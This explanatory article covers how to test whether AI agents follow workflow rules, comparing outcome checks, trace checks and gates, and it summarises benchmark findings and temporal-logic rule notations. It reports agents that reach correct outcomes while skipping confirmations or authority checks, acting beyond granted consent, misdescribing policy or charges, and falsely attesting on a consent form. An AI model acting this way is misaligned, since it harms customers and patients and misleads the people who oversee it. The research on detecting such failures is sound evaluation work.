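# Evaluating whether AI agents follow workflow rules

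## What is a workflow rule, and how can an agent's compliance with it be tested?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools over several steps. A shop might connect one to its order records and payment system to handle refund requests. A workflow rule specifies how the agent must do a task, rather than the result it should reach. For example, a rule might require the agent to check who is asking before it pays a refund. Testing whether the refund went through doesn't test compliance with workflow rules, because an agent can break every one of them and still send the right amount to the right account.

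At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and writes either a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run one tool with given arguments, such as "refund $60 on order 1182". Software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

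Compliance is rarely a question with ordinary business software because a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in the code. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan et al., 2025) distinguishes agents that similarly run a predefined pipeline from agents that make and revise their plans as results come in. The freedom to revise a plan lets an agent adapt when a customer changes her mind halfway through, but it also lets the agent skip a check.

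### The kinds of rule

Organisations set out how staff must carry out recurring tasks in standard operating procedures (SOPs). A tester can break up an SOP, such as a several-page procedure for refunds, into workflow constraints, which are single rules about which steps must happen, in what order and under what conditions. For example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop whose policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer, check the order's status and obtain an explicit "yes" before it changes anything.

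Take a simplified refund procedure in the same spirit. The agent must verify the customer's identity, read the order, get the customer to confirm the refund, and then pay. Rules for this task come in six kinds:

- A required step has to occur somewhere in the run. The agent must verify the customer's identity.
- A forbidden step must never occur. The agent must not pay the refund to a card that played no part in the purchase.
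- An order constraint relates two steps. Verification comes before payment.
- A condition ties a step to a fact. The agent may pay only if the order record has the status "delivered".
- A count limits repetition. The agent may call the payment tool once per order. (The τ-bench shop policy limits some of its tools in this way.)
- A rule about evidence ties what the agent says to what it has seen or done. It may tell the customer that the refund is on its way only if the trace contains a successful payment call.

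Unlike the other rules, the rule about evidence can't be tested from a list of tool calls alone. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reads (which retrieve information), writes (which change a record) and communications (which go to the user). It then compares each communication with the rest of the trace to check whether prices and dates match what the tools returned, whether the agent described the policy correctly, and whether it did what it claimed to have done. One recurring failure it found in GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was promising an action once the user had confirmed it and then never making the tool call.

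Workflow rules written in everyday language can be ambiguous. "Verify before paying" could mean that both steps must happen, or only that verification must happen at some point before any payment, in which case a run with no payment complies. Someone has to choose between these meanings before a program can check the rule, which is one reason researchers write such rules in formal languages.

### What the final state can reveal

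An outcome check tests only the final answer or the final database. τ-bench is the classic example. A language model plays the customer, and the agent converses with it and calls tools. A program then compares the final database with a goal state that the benchmark's designers annotated beforehand. It also checks whether the agent's replies contained certain required information. A run earns a reward of 1 if it passes both tests and 0 otherwise. The original release had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *Τ bench*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru.

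One reason to grade by comparing databases is that the agent can take any route to the goal. This matters because two conversations about the same refund never run quite alike when a language model plays the customer. The comparison is also inexpensive and gives the same result every time.

Nor is an outcome check blind to policy in general. If the policy forbids a refund on an undelivered order, the goal state contains no refund, and an agent that pays one fails. What the check misses are the rules whose violation leaves no mark on the data it compares. Whether the customer said "yes" before or after the payment, or at all, makes no difference to the order table. (If the verification tool wrote a timestamp into the database, a final-state check could catch late verification too, so the boundary depends partly on what the system records.)

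Yao and colleagues acknowledged this gap, describing a reward of 1 as necessary but not sufficient for a proper run. Their example was an agent that processes a return without the user's explicit confirmation. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, added a telecom setting in which both the user and the agent can use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). *Willful Disobedience* (2026) notes that the τ²-bench reward still leaves out required confirmations, checks after an action and rules about mandatory tools, and reports violations in runs with a perfect score. In some of these runs, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade.

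Repeating a test does not reveal rule violations that the test cannot detect. τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three attempts in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass^k therefore exposes agents that succeed inconsistently. But if success only requires the final database to match the expected one, an agent that skips a required confirmation every time can still have a perfect pass^k.

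### One refund, four traces

A process check tests the trace against the workflow constraints, usually after the agent has finished. A gate is a program outside the model that inspects a proposed tool call before it runs and allows or refuses it.

In four hypothetical runs, a genuine customer asks for a $60 refund on a delivered order. The database ends up the same in all four, with one $60 refund on the right order. The gate in the last column blocks the payment tool unless there is both a verified identity and a confirmation.

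| What the agent did | Outcome check | Check of the finished trace | Gate on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, read the order, got confirmation, paid | Pass | Pass | Allows the payment |
| Verified, read the order, paid without confirmation | Pass | Fail: no confirmation | Refuses the payment |
| Read the order, got confirmation, paid, then verified | Pass | Fail: verification came too late | Refuses the payment |
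| Verified, read the order, tried to pay and met a refusal, got confirmation, paid | Pass | Pass if only completed steps count; fail if attempts count | Refuses the early payment, allows the later one |

The outcome check receives only the final database, so it must give the same verdict to runs that end with identical databases. The runs that skipped confirmation or verified late are false passes, meaning that they pass the outcome check but fail the process check. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, records the two verdicts separately for every run in order to count false passes, which turn out to be common.

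A process check can still miss violations if it checks the wrong things. Anthropic's guide includes an illustrative evaluation of a refund agent that combines a test of the final state with a list of required calls: verify the identity, process a refund of at most $100, and send a confirmation. If the grader tests only that each call occurs, an agent that verifies the customer's identity after issuing the refund will pass. The list also doesn't require the customer's agreement, which is different from a confirmation sent afterwards. The grader would need to check the order of the calls to catch the first fault and read the messages to catch the second.

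The gate works differently because it checks individual calls before any money moves. With the gate in place, the run without confirmation could not have ended as the table shows. After the refusal, the agent might ask the customer and try again, producing the run in the bottom row, or it might give up, and the outcome check would report a failure. Adding a gate therefore changes the behaviour under test, so an evaluator cannot treat the gate's log as a record of what the agent would have done without it.

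The score for the early attempt in the bottom row should depend on what the evaluator wants to know. The attempt did no harm, but with a policy-permissive tool (one that carries out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it), it would have sent the money before the customer agreed.

A gate also checks only the actions that pass through it. In the run with late verification, the agent read the customer's order before it knew who was asking, and a gate on the payment tool would not prevent that. Confirmation is also hard to check, because the customer gives it in a sentence and a gate works most easily on structured data. Yu and colleagues address this by letting the agent only prepare a draft in their default set-up. The customer confirms the draft's fields, and the surrounding software submits the draft if its fields match the confirmed values. This guarantees the order of draft,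 confirmation and submission, but not that the agent gave a legally required notice or refrained from misleading promises. The benchmark tests for those afterwards, partly with an LLM judge, a language model that grades the trace.

### Telling, enforcing and training

There are three broad ways to get an agent to follow a procedure, and τ-bench uses two of them and mentions the third. It puts the policy in the agent's prompt, the instructions that the model reads at the start of a run. It also builds some of the rules into the tools, which reject certain calls that break them. Finally, it names fine-tuning, further training of the model on suitable examples, as a possible remedy for agents that fail to follow the rules.

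Prompting takes the least effort of these, because anyone who can edit the SOP can edit the prompt, and the rule can be as vague as ordinary language allows. Whether the agent complies then depends on the model and can vary from run to run.

Enforcement moves the decision outside the model. A gate that requires a verified identity will refuse an unverified payment, whatever led the model to attempt it, provided that every route to payment goes through the gate and someone has written the rule correctly. This means more work for the designer, who has to turn each rule into something a program can test.

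Training changes the model itself so that it habitually follows the procedure. *MUA-RL* is an example of the general technique, applying reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while conversing with a user. In reinforcement learning, runs that score well make similar behaviour more likely, so what the model learns depends on what the score measures. If the score checked only the outcome, the refund without confirmation would score as high as the proper one.

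Prompts, trained habits and gates can work together, and a deployed agent may well have some of each. To test a prompt or a trained habit, an evaluator measures how often the model complies. Testing a gate means checking whether its rules cover the right calls and whether the agent can still finish its work.

### When the process matters, and when it does not

The law sometimes governs how an agent handles a request, as well as the result. Yu and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who reports an unauthorised transaction by phone. If the bank wants written confirmation, a United States rule, Regulation E, requires it to tell the customer so and give the address during the call. Two agents can file identical disputes even though only one of them gave this notice, and a customer who wasn't told is worse off. However, a failed process check in their benchmark means only that the run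 broke a rule as the benchmark encodes it, and they state explicitly that this is not a finding of illegality.

Auditing is another reason to check an agent's steps as well as its result, because a firm that has to explain a decision needs both. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) warn in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* of failures that nobody can trace to a component because nobody examined what the planner, the tools and the model each contributed.

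An agent can also reach the right outcome by luck. The agent that verified identity after paying caused no loss only because the customer was genuine. The same behaviour with an impostor would lose $60, and a test suite with only honest customers would never reveal the problem. Gritta and colleagues describe subtler cases, such as an agent that infers the right answer from a search snippet without opening the source, or one whose errors happen to cancel out. Flaws in the test can also let an agent pass by accident. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench's simulated user occasionally ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never got to carry it out, and some runs passed as a result.

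In other cases, departing from the procedure does little harm. *Willful Disobedience* reports that agents added $248 and $259 without the calculator tool their instructions required, and got the correct sum, $507. Whether that deserves a failing grade depends on how often the model gets such sums wrong and how much harm a wrong sum would do. For much coding work, Anthropic's guide recommends unit tests of what the finished code does and a general review of its quality, with checks on particular tool calls only where a task needs them. That seems right when mistakes are easy to undo and nobody relies on the record of how the work was done. If a rule merely describes one usual way to reach a result, testing for compliance will also fail agents that find a better way.

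An agent can also follow the procedure closely and still get the wrong answer. On one research question about Formula 1 scores, Gritta and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 97 points out of 100 for following the prescribed steps, but its answer was wrong. The larger GPT-4.1 did the final addition without the required tool and got 84 points, but its answer was right.

People can disagree about whether a test's expected result is right. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a τ²-bench flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic considers this a creative solution that the test was too rigid to count as correct. An airline might reasonably consider it a failure, and no check can settle the disagreement until somebody decides whether the policy was meant to allow the loophole.

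## How often do agents get the right result by the wrong process?

In tests published in 2026, the share of successful runs that broke a workflow rule ranged from 14% to 96%, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of that spread reflects how well the models follow rules. Much of it probably reflects differences in the rules themselves, because a tester who writes more or stricter rules will find more violations in the same runs.

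The 96% comes from CXBENCH, the benchmark for regulated customer service, which sets a demanding standard for a clean run.

### What a run must do to pass

CXBENCH has 120 tasks, 20 each from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The agent receives a customer's opening message, policy instructions and a set of tools. A language model plays the customer from a sheet of private facts, which the agent can learn only by asking or by looking up records. In one banking task, the customer complains that a cash machine paid out $60 but took $100 from the account. The agent has tools to classify the error, draft a dispute and record the notices it gives.

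The process rules come from what Yu and colleagues call rule cards. They extracted 55 obligations from published regulations and merged duplicates, leaving 53 cards. Each card lists its source, when the obligation applies, what the agent must do, what evidence of this should appear in the trace and how to grade it. Three software engineers reviewed the cards.

In the Regulation E dispute, only one of two agents tells the customer to confirm the report in writing. Both runs pass the outcome check, which compares each filed dispute with the customer's private facts. The process check fails the run whose trace contains no notice. The customer's approval of the draft doesn't make up for the missing notice, since it only authorises the filing and is separate from the written confirmation the bank wants.

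Even in this clear case, the testers chose when the notice had to come. Regulation E ties it to the time of the oral report, but Yu and colleagues check that it comes before the agent asks the customer to approve the draft. An agent that gave the notice just after the approval would fail, even though the customer would still end the call knowing what to send and where.

A program checks the order of steps, the use of tools and whether the submitted form matches the approved draft. An LLM judge (GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model) then works through a checklist of language questions, such as whether the agent promised a result it couldn't guarantee. The judge labels each finding critical, major or minor, but the label doesn't affect the verdict, so even one minor failure fails the run.

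### How many successes are false passes

Yu and colleagues ran seven models once on each task, for 840 runs. Of these, 582 (69.29%) reached the right outcome, but only 116 (13.81%) also passed the process check. The other 466, or 80.07% of the runs with the right outcome, broke at least one rule.

| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and process | False passes as a share of right outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
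| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 96% |

The models rank differently when they are scored on process as well as outcome. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash tie on outcomes, but GLM-5.1 passes both checks more often. GPT-5.4 ranks fifth on outcomes and second on passing both checks. Its outcome rate is within two percentage points of that of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so a test of outcomes alone would show almost no progress between them. But GPT-5.4 passes both checks about eight times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

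The smaller differences between models may be noise. With 120 runs per model, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of passing both checks is 15% to 30% for GLM-5.1 and 8% to 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only six of the 21 pairs of models differ significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Results vary even more across domains than across models. In banking, agents reached the right outcome in 94.29% of runs but passed both checks in only 5.71%. In government benefits, the figures were 84.29% and 4.29%. Agents did best in telecommunications and utilities, passing both checks in 26.43% of runs in each. Healthcare had the fewest false passes (11.43% of runs), but only because agents reached the right outcome in just 13.57% of runs.

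Agents also break rules in less regulated work. In a March 2026 study, Cao and colleagues evaluated agents on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks along four axes: utility (whether the agent completed the task), efficiency (the time, text and tool calls it used), interaction quality (how well it served the user) and procedural integrity (whether it obeyed the policy and told the truth). They counted a τ-bench success only if the run also passed six yes-or-no tests from the last two axes. The agent had to obey the policy, describe it correctly, report data correctly, act as it said it would, respect the user's wishes and answer direct questions. They called a run that completed the task but failed any of these tests a "corrupt success".

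They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt in both domains, while Mistral-Large-3 had the highest rate, 78% in the airline tasks. As in CXBENCH, the models ranked differently once violations counted. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% under τ-bench's own scoring but lost by 16% to 27% when the six tests were included. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

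These failures were hard to predict from scores on the other axes. In the airline tasks, Mistral-Large-3 answered users' questions in 99% of runs but reported data accurately in only 45%.

GPT-5 also judged the runs in this study, including its own. To check its judgments, the researchers read all 131 airline runs it had flagged as corrupt successes and agreed on 124. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but because the researchers read only flagged runs, they couldn't tell how many violations GPT-5 missed.

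Neither study tested an OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.4 as an agent. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but only as judges. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) provides the best evidence on models released since mid-2026. It tested 14 models on simulated patient advocacy, in which the agent has to arrange care for a patient by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. The researchers built the 47 cases from anonymized real ones. Each time the agent acts, a program checks whether it has the necessary permission and evidence and whether the case prohibits the action. No LLM judge contributes to the grade.

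Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke a rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of its completed runs, so it completed only 52.5% of cases without breaking a rule. Grok 4.6 also completed 52.5% without breaking a rule, although it completed only 66.0% overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra broke a rule in only 14% of its completed runs, compared with 40% for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

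So the problem persists in recent models, including the one that completes the most work. Comparing the 80% in CXBENCH with the 28% in BABA-Bench can't show whether newer models are more careful, because the tasks and rules are different. In particular, BABA-Bench's grade leaves out another 134 rules of conduct that require judgement about the conversation.

### Omissions, false statements and harmful actions

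A false pass can mean anything from a missing formality to an unauthorised charge. In one CXBENCH insurance run, GPT-5.4-mini made some errors that were much more serious than others. The customer wanted the insurer to review a possible total loss. The agent read the policy summary, checked the risk, drafted the request and recorded two notices to the customer. It then corrected the draft, the customer approved the new version, and the software submitted the right request.

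The program found that the agent had never checked whether the person reporting the loss was authorized to do so. The LLM judge found that the agent had not looked up the existing claim first and had not properly carried the notices over from the first draft to the corrected one. The missing authority check could let a stranger interfere with someone else's policy, while the fault with the notices looks much more like a paperwork error. Either fault alone would have failed the run.

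In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues read, the three models tended to fail in different ways. Of Kimi-K2-Thinking's errors, 78% concerned policy, mostly misdescribing it. For example, it told one customer about a nonexistent 48-hour free cancellation window. Mistral-Large-3 most often got data wrong, for example by inventing a flight or miscalculating a refund. GPT-5's most common error was breaking the policy, by offering compensation it had no authority to give or transferring customers to human staff unnecessarily.

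Their tallies for the three models add up to 178 errors. Of these, 95 (53%) were false statements about data or policy and 50 (28%) were breaches of policy, some of which were offers the agent never carried out. This makes sense because τ-bench's outcome check already fails many runs in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database, so the violations that remain among the successful runs are disproportionately things the agent said.

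These errors can still harm customers. Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his agreement and charged his gift card $209. τ-bench counted the run as a success because the upgrade and the payment method were right. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a departure time of 5 p.m. for a flight that left at 11 p.m. GPT-5 read in a customer's record that she had regular membership but called her a Gold member in its note to the human agent taking over, which could have led to compensation she wasn't entitled to.

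Agents seem to do what a policy explicitly forbids less often than they fail to do what it requires. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes 2,640 trials with at least one explicit prohibition. Agents passed every check for forbidden actions in 91.2% of those trials, and most failures came from missing a required part of the task. The 91.2% figure makes agents look somewhat better than they are, because an agent that gives up early has little opportunity to do anything forbidden.

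Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, found the same pattern in 17 models. They extracted procedures from about 350,000 real customer-support transcripts at the software company Dialpad and its clients' organisations, and turned them into 500 test scenarios with simulated users and tools. Five LLM judges rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on several qualities. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.68 for respecting the limits that a procedure set, but only 3.51 for following its steps. Even the weakest model, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 3.44 for respecting limits, against 1.38 for following steps. The researchers conclude that outright policy violations were comparatively rare. (At the extreme, an agent can skip the procedure and still answer correctly, which *One Step at a Time* (2026) counts separately.)

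The results for patient advocacy are less reassuring. In 164 of the 254 completed runs that broke a rule in BABA-Bench, the agent acted without the necessary permission. In 126 it acted or sent a message without evidence, and in 88 it took a prohibited action. Some runs fall into more than one group. Most permission failures concerned the patient's consent, and the most common kind was exchanging the patient's information without it. In these cases, the agent skips a question to the patient and its next message discloses private data, so the omission leads directly to a harmful action.

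In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 got his consent to deal with his primary care office. It then ticked a box on the consent form stating that he had reviewed when the authorisation would end and how to revoke it, though it had raised neither with him. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing the consent that covered only the primary care office. All sixteen runs that reached the right outcome in this case included the same false statement on the form.

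Vasudevan and colleagues found little sign that agents break rules to save effort. Completed runs with a violation took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for runs without one. When the same model worked on the same case, the run with the violation was still six steps longer on average. Failures also tended to recur rather than occur at random. When a model missed a permission in a case, it missed one again in at least one of its other two runs 68% of the time.

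Permission failures were only somewhat less common when agents opened a guide on obtaining consent. They did so in 76% of runs, and 29% of those runs still had a permission failure, compared with 39% of the rest. The agents chose whether to open the guide, so the guide may not have caused even this modest difference.

Giving two models a verified route through each case improved results much more. The share of clean, complete runs rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that these models mainly struggle to find a valid route rather than to carry one out. But a safe route has to include the consents that the case requires, so the models also no longer had to notice which consents were missing.

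Pressure from the user may make agents more likely to get the right result by the wrong process. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tested agents under pressures such as urgency and appeals to authority, and found that strong task success often came with a sharp drop in compliance.

### How the rules affect the rate

When breaking any one rule fails the run, the false-pass share rises quickly with the number of rules. Suppose that an agent satisfies each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others. With *n* rules, its false-pass share, meaning the share of its successful runs that break at least one rule, is 1 − *pⁿ*. An agent that satisfies each rule 95% of the time would have a false-pass share of 23% with five rules, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. With ten rules, an agent would reach the 80% seen in CXBENCH if it broke each rule only about 15% of the time.

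Real violations are not independent, but the general effect still appears in practice. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) grouped 375 web tasks by the number of policies in force. The completion rate was roughly constant across groups, but the rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% with one policy to 7.1% with more than five. The agents were from an older generation, and the groups contained different tasks, so the number of policies may not explain the whole drop.

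In BABA-Bench, the share of completed runs that broke a rule rose from 11% in light cases to 24% in standard ones and 45% in hard ones. Part of this rise comes from how difficulty is scored, since the score counts the permissions the agent has to obtain, along with delays, deadlines and the parties it must find.

Yu and colleagues tested whether any one rule was responsible for their result by removing, one at a time, the 35 program-checked rules that agents had broken at least once. Excluding GPT-4o-mini, only three removals raised any model's count of fully passing runs. The largest gain was for Qwen3.6-Plus, from 18 runs to 24, after they removed a rule that the agent must read the policy summary before checking the reporter's authority. That rule comes from an institution's workflow rather than the cited regulations.

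This shows that no single program-checked rule inflates the headline false-pass share much. Removing several rules at once could still lower it more, because a run that breaks three rules fails even after any one of them is removed. The split of false passes between the grader's two parts is a better guide. The LLM judge alone rejected 329 of the 466, the program alone rejected 38, and both rejected the other 99. Removing the program's rules would therefore lower the false-pass share only from 80% to 74%, while removing the judge's checklist would lower it to 24%.

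Most of the 80% therefore depends on the judge's checklist and on how accurately the judge applies it. The judge agreed with a human expert on about 88% of the traces used to develop it. The 24% is close to BABA-Bench's 28%, which also comes from a program alone, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence. I would treat roughly a quarter as the better-supported figure for violations that a program can establish, and 80% as an estimate that depends on what else the testers require.

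Pass rates also depend on the judge. Laskar and colleagues had five judges grade the same conversations by the same criteria. GPT-5.4 passed 33.8% of the scenarios when GPT-5.5 was the judge and 58.6% when Gemma-4-31B was, with a mean of 45.0% across all five. It passed 90.6% when graded by a simple program, which checked only that the agent called the required tools, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool and ended the conversation. The gap was wider for the small model Ministral-8B, which scored 86.8% with the program and averaged 10.8% with the judges. These gaps are not false-pass rates, because the judges also considered whether the agent had completed the task.

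Their results may also understate what the models can do, since they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum where the settings allowed it. When Vasudevan and colleagues minimized Muse Spark 1.2's reasoning, the share of runs that reached every outcome fell by 8.5 percentage points, and the share that did so without a violation fell by 27.0 points. However, Laskar and colleagues kept only scenarios that GPT-5.5 had already handled successfully, which probably made the test easier.

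None of the headline rates accounts for severity. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own six tests and suggest weighting violations by operational risk. In CXBENCH, a tester could start by counting only the failures the judge labels critical. Until someone does, the 80% figure is good evidence that agents often skip things a regulated firm requires, but we can't reliably infer from it how often they harm a customer.

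Comparisons between models under the same rules are more reliable than the rates. The five judges in the customer-support study differed by almost 25 percentage points on GPT-5.4's pass rate, but all five ranked it first.

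## How is a workflow rule written so that a program can check it?

Researchers write machine-checkable workflow rules in several notations, from a list of steps to formulas in temporal logic. Richer notations can express more of a procedure, but they also allow more mistakes that let a bad run pass.

### Lists and graphs of steps

The simplest notation is an ordered list, which for the refund would be "verify, read the order, get confirmation, pay". A program that requires an exact match will fail an agent for harmlessly reading the order twice, so a tester may allow other calls between the listed steps. But then an agent that pays first, and afterwards completes all four steps and so pays again, also passes. To prevent this, the tester needs a second rule that allows only one payment.

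A list also fixes the order of steps whose order doesn't matter. The agent can read the refund policy before or after the order record, but a list has to put one of them first. A graph of prerequisites avoids this by linking each action only to the steps that must come before it.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, built a benchmark on such graphs, which they later renamed SOPBench. For each action that fulfils a user's request, they wrote down the constraints that the agent has to verify first. The constraints combine in four ways:

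- Single: the agent may renew a vehicle's registration only if the vehicle has valid insurance.
- And: the agent may schedule a driving test only if the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test.
- Or: the user can prove who they are with either a password or a social security number.
- Chain: before renewing insurance, the agent must verify that the user has a registered vehicle, and then that the vehicle currently has insurance.

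These can nest, and a verification step can have prerequisites of its own.

The agent reads the rules in its prompt and works with tools that don't enforce them. A reference program with the same tools and data enforces the rules in code. A run passes only if the agent never took an action whose constraints were unmet, its final database matches the reference program's, and every action came after the verifications that the graph requires.

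The graph test is meant to catch agents that guess instead of checking the constraints. Suppose a user is 17 and has passed the knowledge test, and the agent schedules the driving test without checking either fact. Both constraints happen to hold and the database ends up right, so only the graph test fails the run. The benchmark also varies which constraints hold, so that guessing sometimes produces a wrong outcome too. For example, three constraints joined by "and" have eight combinations, and only one permits the action.

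The scores are now out of date. On 663 tasks in banking, driver licensing, healthcare, libraries and online shopping, GPT-4o passed 69%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, attempted only the healthcare tasks and passed 92% of them.

### State machines and process mining

In some procedures, the next step depends on the result of an earlier one. A phone company's support agent might have to check the customer's SIM card, then have the customer reseat it if it is missing, pass the case to human staff if it is locked, or move on if it works. A state machine suits this kind of procedure. It consists of a set of states, such as "unverified", "verified" and "paid", and a table that lists which steps the agent may take in each state and which state follows.

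The drawback is that a state machine has to encode every permitted path. If five checks must precede a payment but may come in any order, the machine needs 32 states before the payment, one for each subset of checks the agent might have completed. Five rules of the form "no payment before this check" express the same requirement.

Researchers on business processes worked on this problem long before language-model agents existed. Their field, process mining, studies how organisations work from the event logs that their software records. One branch, conformance checking, compares a log with a model of how the process should run. Wil van der Aalst's *Process Mining* (2016) is a standard textbook. In 2007, Maja Pesic, Helen Schonenberg and van der Aalst presented DECLARE, a language for modelling a process as a set of rules. A DECLARE model permits any sequence of steps that the rules don't forbid,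 whereas a flowchart permits only the paths drawn in it. This suits agents, which rarely follow the same sequence of steps twice.

Each DECLARE rule stands for a formula in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) for reasoning about software. DECLARE applies the logic to finite traces because a business case, like an agent's run, ends.

### Temporal logic for agents

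*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adapts this approach to tool calls. A trace is a numbered list of calls, each with a tool name, arguments and a result. The smallest statements in the language, called atomic propositions, are true or false of a trace. They cover whether the agent called a tool, with which arguments, how many times and with what result, and whether its first call to one tool came before its first call to another. Users can add their own propositions.

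Temporal operators turn these statements into rules about time. G means "at every point from here on" and F means "here or at some later point". One of Elkoussy and Perez's examples is:

G(search → F cite)

The rule requires every search to be eventually followed by a citation. In the trace "search, read, search, cite", the first and third calls are searches, and the citation at the fourth call satisfies the rule for both. The second call isn't a search, so it doesn't require a citation. The trace therefore follows the rule, but one more search at the end would break it.

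Another operator, W ("weak until"), expresses a prerequisite:

(not pay) W verify

This means that the agent makes no payment until it verifies, and if it never verifies, it never pays. A run with no payment complies. AgentLTL also has a ready-made proposition, Before(verify, pay), which is false if either call is missing. An agent that rightly declines a refund makes no payment, so it would satisfy the first version and violate the second. "Verify before paying" can mean either, and a rule-writer who picks the wrong one will misgrade every run that ends without a payment.

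The search rule has the meaning just described only if "search" is true at the positions where a search happens and false at all others. Elkoussy and Perez's formal appendix instead defines the built-in propositions over the whole trace, so if the agent calls search once, "the agent called search" is true at every position. The formula then requires only that a run containing a search also contain a citation, so a run that cites first and searches afterwards passes. The language allows custom propositions, so a user could restore the usual meaning by writing one about the call at the current position.

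A quantifier such as "for every" makes a rule apply to each item separately. Suppose an agent reads order 1182 and then pays refunds on both 1182 and 1183. This run satisfies the rule "no payment before reading an order", even though the agent never read 1183. To catch the second refund, the rule has to cover each order: "for every order x, no payment on x before the agent reads x".

The language can also express the evidence rule from the refund example, which requires every name, file path or number in the final answer to appear in a tool result. An answer that contains none of these passes automatically. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 code repositories. Telling the models to answer only from what they had retrieved raised the share of answers that passed the evidence rule, but for the two larger models, most of the additional passes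 were refusals.

A common problem in these evaluations is that an agent can pass a rule that never applied. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow a repository's policies, addresses this by splitting every rule into two functions. The first finds the occasions on which the rule applies. The second judges each occasion as satisfied, violated or, if the record doesn't contain enough evidence to tell, undetermined. The first function has to look for the situation that triggers the rule, not for what the rule requires. For example, if a program checked "every payment needs a receipt" by looking for receipts instead of payments, it would pass a run that had payments but no receipts.

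### From rules to a score

Instead of failing a run for any single violation, AgentLTL gives each rule a weight and computes a compliance score:

C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules ÷ total weight)

The refund example below uses invented weights and assumes that the software logs the customer's confirmation and the receipt as events.

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| No payment before verification | 4 |
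| No payment before the customer confirms | 3 |
| Exactly one payment | 2 |
| Every payment is eventually followed by a receipt | 2 |
| No payment before the agent reads the order | 1 |

The weights add up to 12. An agent that skips the confirmation but does everything else properly scores 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. One that verifies the customer only after paying scores 1 − 4/12 = 0.67. An agent that does nothing breaks only the rule about exactly one payment, so it scores 1 − 2/12 = 0.83, higher than either of the others. If the tester had written the three "no payment before" rules with the Before proposition, this agent would break those too and score 1 − 10/12 = 0.17. An average compliance score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules and how they were written.

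Elkoussy and Perez generate their own rules from a reference run of each task and sort these rules into six layers. The weights in this table come from their paper, but the refund examples are hypothetical.

| Layer | What each rule tests | Example | Weight per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent took the right branch and not the wrong one | Refund to the card, no store credit | 2.0 |
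| Arguments from the prompt | A call used a value that the task states | Look up order 1182 | 1.5 |
| Whole sequence | All the required calls occur in order | Verify, read, confirm, pay | 4.0 |
| Pairs | One particular call precedes another | Verify before paying | 3.0 |
| Counts | A tool ran the required number of times, or never | One payment | 3.0 |
| Exact arguments | Every argument is right, including computed ones | Pay $55 after a $5 return fee | 1.0 |

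The layers keep one kind of mistake from dominating the score. An early error in a sum makes every later argument wrong too, so exact arguments carry the least weight. The rules on sequence, pairs and counts carry about 73% of the total weight. A late verification can still count twice because it breaks both a sequence rule and a pair rule, and those two layers tended to fail together in tests.

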